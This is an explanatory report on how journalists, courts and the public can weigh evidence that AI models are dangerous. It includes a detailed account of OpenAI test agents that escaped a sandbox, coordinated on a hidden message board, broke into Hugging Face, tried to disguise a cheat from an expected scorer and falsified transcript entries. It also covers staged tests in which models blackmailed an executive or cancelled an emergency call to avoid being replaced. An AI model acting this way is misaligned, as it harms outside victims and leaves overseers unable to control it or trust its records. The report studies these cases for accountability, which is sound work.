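# Making technical evidence of AI danger legible to journalists, courts and the public

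## What outsiders must establish about evidence of a dangerous model

A large language model is a computer program that a company trains on vast amounts of text to answer questions, write code and, when connected to other software, carry out tasks by itself. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their models for dangerous behaviour, including help with weapons or hacking, deception, and attempts to get round human control. Some of their findings reach outsiders through a company's own report, a leak or a lawsuit that forces disclosure. Those outsiders must then decide how strong the evidence is, though most can neither repeat the tests nor understand the technical record without help.

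Journalists, judges and jurors have already had difficulty judging technical evidence about car software, accounting systems and blood tests. AI adds a complication because the model under suspicion produces fluent English. Its output can read like a threat or a confession, and an untrained reader may understand every word and still misjudge what happened.

### The kinds of evidence

Much of the evidence consists of scores from evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The model's developer or a hired tester usually runs them. The Max Planck Society's July 2026 article *AI agents and cybersecurity* gives typical figures from a hacking test called ExploitGym. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 of 898 real software flaws, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120, and the next-best model exploited 15. The companies run the test themselves, in coordination with the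 researchers who built it. A reader can tell from these scores that Mythos Preview has an ability the third-place model mostly lacks, but not how many attempts it had at each flaw or which safeguards were off.

A transcript is the record of one run or conversation. It contains the instructions, the model's output and, for an agent, its actions. An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps, for example by running code or sending messages. A chat transcript may fill a page, but an agent's can be longer than anyone will read. When the non-profit tester METR investigated the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI agents into the AI company Hugging Face, it had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of word fragments long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the team spent roughly $400,000 on AI to analyse them.

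Many transcripts include a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. It reads like a person thinking aloud, which makes it the most quotable part of the record. It is also the easiest to over-interpret, because it may not reflect what drives the model's behaviour. A system log is a record that a computer automatically keeps of its activity, with details such as the time, account, command and network address. It is useful because it is separate from what the model writes. If a model writes that it deleted a file, outsiders can check the log to see whether the file was deleted.

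Internal documents (emails, incident reports, risk assessments, release checklists) are mostly evidence of what a company knew and when, and less of the model's behaviour. Testimony from employees or experts can supply context that the documents lack, but it depends on someone's memory and motives. Some behaviour needs no record, because anyone can type the same words into a public model and see the response.

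### Four questions and one screenshot

Outsiders need to answer four questions about any evidence that a model is dangerous. Is the record genuine, meaning that it comes from where the person presenting it says it does? Is it complete, with everything a reader needs to make sense of it? Has it been interpreted correctly? Does it show a general tendency or one odd run?

In a hypothetical case, someone posts a screenshot of a chat in which a model says it will disable its monitoring before continuing with the task.

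Anyone can fake a screenshot of a chat in a minute by editing the text of a web page in a browser, so a screenshot alone proves very little. Investigators have ways of tracing a file to its source, but a screenshot gives them little to work with. If the person who posted it also hands over the original chat record from the company's servers, and the record contains the same text, then the screenshot is genuine, but this shows only that the model produced those words.

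Outsiders must also establish what the screenshot leaves out. Most chat products give the model a block of instructions, called the system prompt, that the user's screen does not show. If the instruction was to play a rogue computer in a thriller, the model's sentence is dialogue. If the instruction was to finish the job whatever stood in the way, the sentence shows how the model responds to pressure, which may still matter because real customers write instructions like that. If the instruction was that the security team runs the monitoring and nobody may touch it, the same sentence is a plan to break a rule.

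A reader who has the full text can still misunderstand a model's statement that it disabled monitoring. Engineers often switch off monitoring for ordinary reasons. For example, when they move a database, they may turn off the alarm that sounds whenever it goes offline. If the model turned off that alarm because the user had asked it to move the database, it was doing routine work. The setting matters as much as the wording. A model in a plain chat window with no tools cannot disable anything, but an agent with control of a company's server can, and the server's log would show whether it did. If an agent disables monitoring on a mock server in a staged test, that is real evidence about the model, even though no real monitoring was at risk.

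Staged tests can also mislead because models do not behave identically for every audience. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, *Scientific American*, September 2026) describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, kept the tasks the same and varied only who was asking. The effects were small on average, but employees of AI companies tended to get more cautious answers. A developer's own tests may therefore make a model look slightly better than it would in ordinary use. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, so the effect is harder to spot from a transcript.

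The last thing to establish is how many times the prompt was run. Language models choose their words partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If the sentence appears with probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, someone who tries once has a 0.1% chance of getting the screenshot, and someone who tries 2,000 times has an 86% chance. Their screenshots would be identical, but at 95% confidence, one hit in a single planned run suggests a true rate of at least 2.5%, while one hit in 2,000 runs suggests a rate between about one in 80,000 and one in 360.

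The arithmetic also limits what a company can say in reply. If its staff run the prompt 50 times and never see the sentence, the true rate could still be nearly 6%. Even a rare output can be harmful. At a rate of one in 2,000, a product that handles a million such tasks a day would produce the sentence 500 times a day.

A measured rate of dangerous behaviour applies only to the prompt and set-up tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists things that can change behaviour while the model itself stays the same, including the system prompt, input and output filters, the tools it can use and its memory of earlier conversations. The paper uses the term "configuration drift" for the error of testing one arrangement and drawing conclusions about another. To show a general tendency, a tester would have to vary the wording and the set-up and find the behaviour again.

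### How much proof, and for whom

A reporter with the screenshot has to decide whether to publish it, often within days and without the power to compel anyone to hand over evidence. The reporter first has to establish that the screenshot is genuine, because publishing a fake can lead to a retraction or a libel suit. The story can leave other questions unanswered if it admits them. For example, a newspaper can write that it has not seen the system prompt, and it can print the company's explanation alongside the image.

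A judge decides only whether a jury may see the image. In American federal courts, the party offering it needs only enough support for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party claims, though the judge can still exclude a genuine image that would mislead far more than it would inform. After each side has had a chance to explain or attack the image, jurors decide how much weight it deserves. In a civil case they usually decide whether a claim is more likely true than not, and in a criminal case they decide whether the prosecution has proved the charge beyond reasonable doubt.

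The evidence jurors need also depends on the claim. If a plaintiff says the model wrecked his server on 3 March, the log for that day matters a great deal and the rate across 2,000 runs hardly at all. If he says the company sold a product it knew to be unsafe, the rate and any memo that reported it to management become central.

A reader with two minutes cannot check the evidence and has to rely on someone else's checking. That time is best spent looking for three details in the story: who besides the accuser and the company has seen the full transcript, what instructions the model was given, and how many tries it took to get the reported output. If all three are missing, the reader can safely draw only the already widely accepted conclusion that a model can be made to produce such a sentence.

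### What lies out of reach

Several of these details exist only inside the company. Thorsten Holz, a computer-security researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy who helped to build ExploitGym, wrote about this problem in *Who checks what AI can do?*, an August 2026 editorial in *Science*. He said that the most important findings about the most advanced AI are also the hardest to verify, because results from tests of unreleased models and from containment experiments mostly stay in the labs that produce them. When he wrote it, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had just disclosed that research models had got beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz gave the companies credit for reporting this, but said that outside those labs there had been "no way to discover, reproduce, or verify what had happened".

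Holz's description is a little too strong when it comes to discovery. In a *Fortune* opinion piece, *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out that Hugging Face's own security team noticed suspicious activity. A victim can find a break-in from its own logs, though those logs will not contain the intruding agents' instructions. The Anthropic case fits Holz's description much better. Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Nobody detected the break-ins at the time, and Anthropic found them months later, when OpenAI's announcement prompted it to review its records.

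Brundage and colleagues had made the general case in January. Public information, they argue, rarely gives the precise conditions of a test, whether its result generalises, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Publishing more would only partly fill these gaps, because companies have good reason to keep some details confidential (a full account of a safeguard helps people to break it) and much of the rest needs an expert to interpret it. They propose audits in which independent specialists examine non-public material and publish a conclusion, and they sort these audits into four levels by how much the auditors must take on trust.

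| Level of assurance | Typical length | What auditors can detect | What can escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | Cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
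| 3, high | Several years | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Small hidden training runs; selective disclosure | Entirely new methods of evasion |

When they wrote, level 1 was the highest level reached in practice and level 4 looked infeasible. To reliably catch a company reporting its best 50 runs out of 2,000, an auditor would have to work at level 2, which they guess might cost a million dollars or more.

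An audit gives the public another party to trust rather than access to the record itself, and Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, where financial auditors failed. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in audits being adopted. Their confidence that audits will close the gap is harder to accept than their description of it.

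In practice, outside testers have had limited access to models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Outside testers usually get "black-box" access, which lets them question a model and read its output, sometimes including its chain of thought. "White-box" access also lets testers examine the model's internal workings and retrain it, which can expose abilities that questioning alone misses. People who must wait for the public release are worse off still, because safety filters can hide what the model would do without them, and caps on the number of queries may keep the sample too small for the kind of arithmetic the screenshot needed.

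The timing of outside tests also limits what they can catch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a check on the finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, with access comparable to that of internal risk teams and a right to publish. Anthropic could redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Her concern is hard to answer from outside, because a reader cannot tell why a passage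 was redacted. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which would give evaluators full editorial control, rule out payment that depends on their findings, and require them to disclose what access they had.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that the company's chief executive had pledged. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of the agreements, under which six evaluators will work inside OpenAI for four months with restricted access and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. This permission matters to outsiders because a report that the evaluators found nothing means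 little unless readers know where they could look.

### Which evidence needs the developer

Outsiders can get some evidence without the developer's help. They can test a public model, collect users' chats, interview witnesses, read leaked documents and examine the logs of a company that an AI agent attacked. All of this evidence tends to be incomplete. A user's chat lacks the system prompt, and a leak contains only what the leaker chose or managed to take.

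Outsiders need the developer, or an insider willing to leak, to get test results on unreleased models, the number of runs behind a published example, the model's hidden instructions, its unedited chain of thought and the logs from the company's own machines. In a lawsuit, a judge can order the company to produce what it would not give a reporter. This happens during discovery, the stage at which each side can be made to hand over relevant records.

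When anyone can reproduce a public model's behaviour, a sceptic can check a report by trying the prompt. But the company can alter or withdraw the model at any time, and a prompt that once worked may stop working with no sign of whether the original report was false or the company has since fixed the fault. For this reason Charnock and colleagues want outside testers to keep access to the same version after newer ones replace it. Models whose weights (the numbers that training produces) are free to download avoid the problem, since a saved copy does not change.

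## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data sets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face had its own logs of the attack, OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, and three outside researchers later spent six days reading OpenAI's material on terms OpenAI had agreed to. The resulting accounts match on most of what happened but differ on why it happened.

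### How the two companies matched their records

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI system had carried out from start to finish. The company had caught it with software that uses a language model to pick out real threats from daily security alerts. Its staff could retrace the attacker's steps from more than 17,000 logged events, but they could not yet tell whose model it was. They thought it might be a commercial model with its safeguards broken, or a freely downloadable one with none.

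On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data was at risk. Two days later a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on the company's research systems, but nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, its staff made the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response to the attack. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July.

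The credentials alone would not have proved the link, because the agents had found some of them exposed on the public internet, where another attacker could also have found them. The server name and the storage account are much harder to explain as coincidence, and each company had found them in its own records before the two compared their findings.

OpenAI had warning signs weeks before the breach, Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Since May, agents had been leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages that let them install programs without going online. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed both the notes and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alert led responders to a test run whose agents were using the store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need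 to be stopped. The agents' traffic knocked the store offline on 4 July, and responders then found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, and the escape that led to the Hugging Face breach began the next day.

Someone at OpenAI had seen each of these signs, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

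### What the logs could settle

The security writer Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reprinted the summary of a detailed timeline that Hugging Face published in late July. Hugging Face's analysts had recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions between 9 and 13 July. They could do this because Hugging Face had, by luck, retrieved some of the agents' logs while shutting down the attack. The logs were on a machine that a customer was renting from a cloud company, which the agents had taken over and used as a base. The analysts then matched the entries against the logs of Hugging Face's own servers.

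The agents broke into Hugging Face through the software that processes uploaded data sets. The only customer content they opened was five data sets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking, or to CyberGym, a similar test. OpenAI's report describes the same route and adds that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

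Fortune (2026) reported that most of the 17,600 actions failed. It also quoted the observation that every destructive command the agents sent to the cloud systems carried a setting that makes the system simulate the command without carrying it out. An intruder that wanted to avoid damage would leave the same log as one that was testing how much power it had.

Hugging Face also could not tell how many agents were attacking it. The summary of its timeline refers to "the agent" in the singular, probably because so much of the attack came through the one borrowed machine. Reviewers who later read OpenAI's files counted about 700 agents.

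### Why the agents did it

ExploitGym gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to extract a hidden piece of data, called the flag, which proves that the break-in worked. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

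Hugging Face inferred from the files the agents went after that they wanted to steal the answers. It explicitly called this an inference, and it was the natural one at the time. The public explanation changed on 26 August, when researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published their findings from the transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents already had the answers. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, and one of them had checked the method against a real flag.

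The agents held back the flags because they mistakenly expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong route. They had read the public paper about ExploitGym, and their reasoning shows this expectation. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent that submitted the flag would have passed. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to make a cheat look legitimate, and they searched Hugging Face largely for clues about how the scorer worked.

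The logs could not separate these two explanations, because an agent looking for answers and an agent looking for information about the scorer would open the same data sets. Telling them apart required the agents' written reasoning, even though such reasoning is unreliable. The reviewers had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other runs. When it had to name one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records of other runs for about 30%. The reviewers had no time to check the labels closely, and they thought the two motives often blurred together.

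OpenAI's report, published the same day, kept to the older explanation that the agents had tried to find or steal the solutions. The reviewers had not seen that report in advance, and checking it was outside their brief. The reviewers' account is better supported because part of it does not depend on the agents' stated reasons. An agent that can already produce every flag has little use for an answer key. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the reviewers making the same point.

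Looking up answers spoils one test score, but a model that studies how to deceive the marker also gives its developer reason to doubt its other test results.

Forlini also noticed that OpenAI had left out the prompt it gave the agents, and the company did not answer her question about it. Wijk and colleagues describe the instructions without printing them, so readers still depend on people with inside access for the exact wording. OpenAI told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. One agent's reasoning shows that it had registered the limit: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." So the break-in went against the instructions, at least as the reviewers paraphrase them.

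### The terms of the outside review

OpenAI and the reviewers reached their agreement on 29 July. Two of the reviewers worked for METR, and the third was on contract from Redwood. The visit to OpenAI's offices was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days.

The reviewers had seven questions to answer, about the models, the prompts, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the incident. OpenAI had asked for the last question. It also limited the review to 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the reviewers read came from the final week of that period. These dates excluded the use of message boards in training since May and the agents' spread through OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The review also did not cover the safeguards, the extent of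 the security damage or the quality of OpenAI's investigation.

The reviewers could not query the model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this internal research model after the incident, so its own researchers could not use it either. The reviewers also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI supplied data at their request and let them interview nine of its researchers.

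OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The reviewers' private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 to be published, citing intellectual property. The reviewers paraphrased others and marked them with curly brackets. They also stated on the cover that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. This statement is useful because the reviewers have seen the redacted material and can tell readers, who haven't, how much it matters.

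The reviewers found that most of the attack had happened in transcripts they had not been given. When they arrived, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts it had selected, and by the end of that visit they had about 285. To test whether these were enough, they took a random sample of 100 text messages from the message board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the reviewers could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 attack messages and traced a quarter of them.

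The reviewers said so in their draft, and OpenAI responded with 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. OpenAI had selected them with a plain text search for the message board's address, a rule that is easy to understand. This time the reviewers took 100 fresh messages, found the exact action that wrote 93 of them and identified the likely source of six more. They concluded that agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the board's activity. That claim is slightly too strong for the sample, since one miss in 100 is compatible with a true figure as low as 94.5%, but coverage had clearly improved. Because many transcripts had gaps or broke off early, the reviewers estimated that they could read a little over 90% of the activity itself.

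Any outsider who receives a selection of records can use this method if there is a second set of records to sample from. Here the second set was the message board. If OpenAI had handed over only the transcripts, the reviewers could not have told whether the figure was 25% or 95%.

### Records that the agents had altered

On their last visit, the reviewers found that at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts in the larger collection, or about 7%, contained entries in which the agents had falsified what happened at a step. An earlier search for deception had missed this completely.

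Every falsification the reviewers found was small and obvious, the sort of thing an agent does to test whether a method works. The agents' reasoning about tampering always concerned the automated scorer, never human readers. The reviewers also looked for subtler cases and for agents that had rewritten their history, and found neither. They add that a good enough forgery might leave no trace, and that their search missed at least one agent they knew had engaged in falsification.

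For an investigator, the 7% figure matters less than the fact that the agents could tamper with the transcript at all. In this incident they tampered with the record of their actions and, as far as the reviewers could tell, left the reasoning alone, although people tend to trust the record of actions more than the reasoning. A transcript can come straight from OpenAI's servers, untouched by anyone at the company, and still contain a false entry that the agent put there. Authentication would not reveal that entry, so the remedy is to compare the transcript with a record the agent could not access.

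Such records are rarer than one might expect. Hugging Face's reconstruction drew on logs from a machine that the agents controlled. OpenAI collected its copy of the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the cluster that ran it. The reviewers concede that deletions on the 19th could have affected their data, but they think this unlikely because they saw no agent successfully delete a message in the period they studied. The best protection is that the accounts overlap. To tamper undetected, the agents would have had to make consistent changes to the message board, the transcripts and Hugging Face's server logs, and nobody has found a sign that they did.

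OpenAI's report is more reassuring than the reviewers'. OpenAI acknowledges that the agents tried to tamper with their records but found that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, and guessed that a scoring model would have used the same kind of transcript. Both could be right if OpenAI's monitors use a different log, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

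### Using AI to read the records

The message board alone held more than 70,000 messages and files, so the reviewers used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to do most of the reading, including the transcripts. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack had run on the same model.

The AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the reviewers call them "often-unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The more worrying errors tended to understate the agents' misconduct. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, under a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader, asked to look again, suggested that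 the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues saw no evidence that either AI reader had lied, but they say they could not rule out lying and might not have caught it.

*Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) treats the episode as a real-world test of the idea that people can rely on AI to defend them against AI, but goes too far in concluding that the idea fell short. The reviewers say they could not have done the investigation in the time available without AI, and some of their findings depend little on an AI reader's judgement. It makes more sense to ask how the reviewers reached each finding.

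| Finding by Wijk and colleagues | How they reached it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the message board | Text search for the board's address | Misses any agent whose transcript lacks the address |
| About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face | AI labels on every transcript | Some may have taken part only briefly |
| At least 96 transcripts contain falsified entries | AI labels, then follow-up analysis | The search missed some known cases |
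| Most attackers mainly wanted information about the scorer | AI labels on 100 agents' reasoning | Little human checking; motives overlap |
| Agents rarely tried to deceive people | AI labels on every transcript | The AI reader tended to take the agents' side |

The finding in the bottom row deserves the most suspicion because it is the most comforting on the list and the one a sympathetic reader would be most likely to get wrong.

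When Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a downloadable model that it could run on its own machines. The METR team ran into the same filters at first, but OpenAI switched them off for the review. A newspaper or court-appointed expert analysing attack logs would have no such exemption and would probably have to use a downloadable model, as Hugging Face did.

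### Whether it would happen again

The public has little except OpenAI's word on how far the behaviour generalises. The agreement excluded three subjects that METR had included in its July proposal for investigating such incidents: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

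OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. It also reports a test, devised after the incident, of how readily a model attacks infrastructure while taking ExploitGym. The rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. The result is plausible, and the comparison is the right one because the agents in July were running with reduced safeguards. But OpenAI describes some of these experiments as preliminary, and the outside reviewers had no mandate to repeat them.

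Other passages in the same report don't fit the word "outlier" well. OpenAI reviewed the main model's training and found that probing of off-limits infrastructure had increased as training went on, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply. In some cases, training had rewarded the behaviour. OpenAI researchers also told the reviewers that these models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. Wijk and colleagues say that other companies' agents have done so too, citing an incident report from the UK's AI Security Institute. The attack on Hugging Face may well have needed unusual conditions, but the behaviours behind it had appeared earlier.

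### How independent the review was

Online critics argued that the review was not independent, because OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions, supplied the data, could strike out text, and could decline to invite METR next time if it disliked the result. Some compared this unfavourably with air crash investigations, where a public body has its own right of access. Others asked how anyone could explain the agents' cooperation after seeing only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI wiped the earlier message board. One critic thought the reviewers should have refused to take part on those terms.

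The reviewers anticipated the main criticism in a footnote, where they write that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies. They acknowledge that their awareness that they might deter companies from future investigations affected "judgment calls" about drafting, editing and redaction. They also made changes in response to OpenAI's comments on tone and emphasis, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. METR took no fee, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. The reviewers state in their report that the origins of the behaviour were out of scope.

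Taken at face value, this unusually frank footnote means that the report's wording is probably kinder than it would otherwise have been. The text gives some reassurance about the substance. The reviewers contradict OpenAI's account of the motive, report falsified entries where OpenAI reports no effect on its own logs, and record that the transcripts OpenAI first gave them covered only a minority of the attack. A company using its powers to control the story would have tried to change or remove those passages first. The critics have a stronger case about the limits of the inquiry, because even an honest reviewer cannot investigate a question that the contract rules out.

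### Other agreements and other break-ins

These terms were fairly generous compared with METR's earlier arrangements. In October 2025 METR (2025) reviewed the methods OpenAI had used to test how dangerous one of its downloadable models could become if someone retrained it. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval for its text. When Anthropic asked for a review of a risk report that year, it showed METR both the full and redacted drafts. METR (2025) commented publicly on the redactions, so readers could learn whether the cuts were reasonable without learning what Anthropic had cut.

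The Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 had a broader scope. It surveyed what agents might do inside an AI company before any particular disaster, so METR could compare developers but had no single event to reconstruct. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's announcement, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR test internal models, read their chains of thought and examine non-public evidence about how the companies control their agents. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies had a say in which non-public evidence it could use in the public one.

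METR's July proposal would combine the two approaches. According to the technology news site The Decoder, companies would keep a systematic record of agent misbehaviour and investigate the most serious incidents in depth, including the agents' motives and how training produced them. Independent researchers would ideally lead those investigations, or at least review them. The Hugging Face review, agreed a day or so after the proposal appeared, involved independent researchers as METR had proposed but left out the role of training.

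All of these arrangements begin with a company that knows it has an incident and chooses to give an outsider access. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, kept its logs and published its account before OpenAI understood its own part in it. The victims of the Anthropic break-ins hadn't noticed them, so there was no outside record like Hugging Face's log of 17,600 actions to compare with the developer's version.

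## Staged tests in which models blackmail or leak

In a staged test, researchers invent a situation, put a model in it and record what it does. There is no victim with its own logs, but the researchers can publish every instruction and all the output, which OpenAI did not do after the Hugging Face break-in. Aengus Lynch led two such studies, both published by Anthropic. In the first, from June 2025, models from several developers blackmailed an invented executive. In the second, from July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 helped an invented employee leak a safety finding.

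### The blackmail study

Anthropic first reported the blackmail in May 2025, in the system card for Claude Opus 4. A system card is a developer's report on a new model's tests and faults. In a test, the company gave the model emails implying that a newer system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair.

Lynch's team extended the test to 16 models. *Agentic Misalignment*, a blog post by Willison that quotes the study at length, describes the setup. The model works as an email agent at a fictional company called Summit Bridge and reads all its mail. In some versions its instructions set a main goal, such as serving American interests. The emails show that the model will soon be shut down and replaced by one with different values, and that the executive behind the change is having an affair. The instructions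 also require it to analyse its situation and what that means for its goals.

The published rates come from 100 runs per model. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 each, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79. With 100 runs, a result of 96% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 90 to 99%. That range applies only to the exact wording of the scenario tested.

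In a harsher version, the executive was trapped in an overheating server room and the model could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. Seven of the ten models in the chart cancelled the call more than half the time. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94% of runs and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none.

The team released its source code, including the fake emails, so anyone with access to the models could repeat the test or see how the researchers had built it. Willison looked up the server-room alarm, which lists the oxygen level and temperature, gives the code that cancels the rescue, and warns that using it may affect the occupant's safety. With all this in the alarm, the model hardly had to devise a plan. A note in the source code's revision history reads "better murder prompt", which suggests that the researchers had tried at least one other prompt first. A reporter could reasonably ask what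 the earlier prompt had produced.

### What the news reports kept

In passages from the study that Willison quotes, the researchers say they deliberately left the models no other way to achieve their goals. They also say they knew of no real case of such behavior, and that the models preferred ethical routes when these were available.

Fortune magazine covered the story twice. The headline of its report on the system-card test, *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025), reads like an account of a real event, though the summary beneath it includes the words "fictional test". Nolan's article on the full study, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025), was much better. It stated that the scenarios were fictional, gave rates for five models, and quoted the researchers' statement that they had "forced models into binary choices between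 failure and harm".

The headline and opening sentence of that second article still left out the forced choice. They described models turning to blackmail or other unethical means when something threatens their goals or existence, which sounds like a general habit. The article also did not mention the 100 runs, and it called DeepSeek-R1's 79% the lowest rate. That was the lowest in the study's opening chart, which showed only five of the 16 models.

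Lawfare, a publication on law and security, wrote that the models tried to commit crimes at least when they had reason to think that ethical alternatives would fail. Because the finding and its condition are in the same sentence, a reader who quotes that sentence will quote both. Lawfare also reported that Claude Opus 4 cancelled the emergency alert in 65% of simulations, in the middle of a range from 0 to 94%.

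These reports all said in some form that the events were simulated. Famous people who retold an earlier test left out much more. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) examines the historian Yuval Noah Harari's account of GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Harari told television audiences that GPT-4, unable to solve a puzzle websites use to block robots, hired a person through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit and claimed to have a vision impairment. The transcripts show that researchers told the model to hire someone there, gave it an account, a false name and a credit card, and dealt with the worker on its behalf, although the model came up with the lie itself. Harari's version had a basis in OpenAI's system card, which described the episode without mentioning the prompts or the human help.

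Quanta then corrected its essay four days after publication because it had misdescribed how people guided the model. The magazine may also have checked a story told by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton against the wrong experiment. Hinton had described a chatbot that copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced. Quanta compared this with transcripts from Apollo Research, but Hinton told the magazine that his source was a paragraph in Anthropic's Claude 4 system card.

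### The Atlas study

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer and more elaborate test. Claude Opus 4.5 plays Atlas, an assistant to a fictional safety team at Anthropic. Its instructions tell it to be helpful and honest, and to "do the right thing, even when it's hard". A second AI model plays all the human colleagues, following a day-by-day script that forbids them to suggest a leak.

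Early in the story, Atlas helps two colleagues report problems and the team praises it. It then finds a discrepancy in the safety results for a forthcoming model, Claude 5. Anthropic is about to announce that the model resists an attack even when the attacker supplies 150 examples of bad behaviour, but an older file records that it failed after 15. Atlas reports this to the team and then to the company's leadership, which reviews the evidence and goes ahead, and Atlas accepts the decision.

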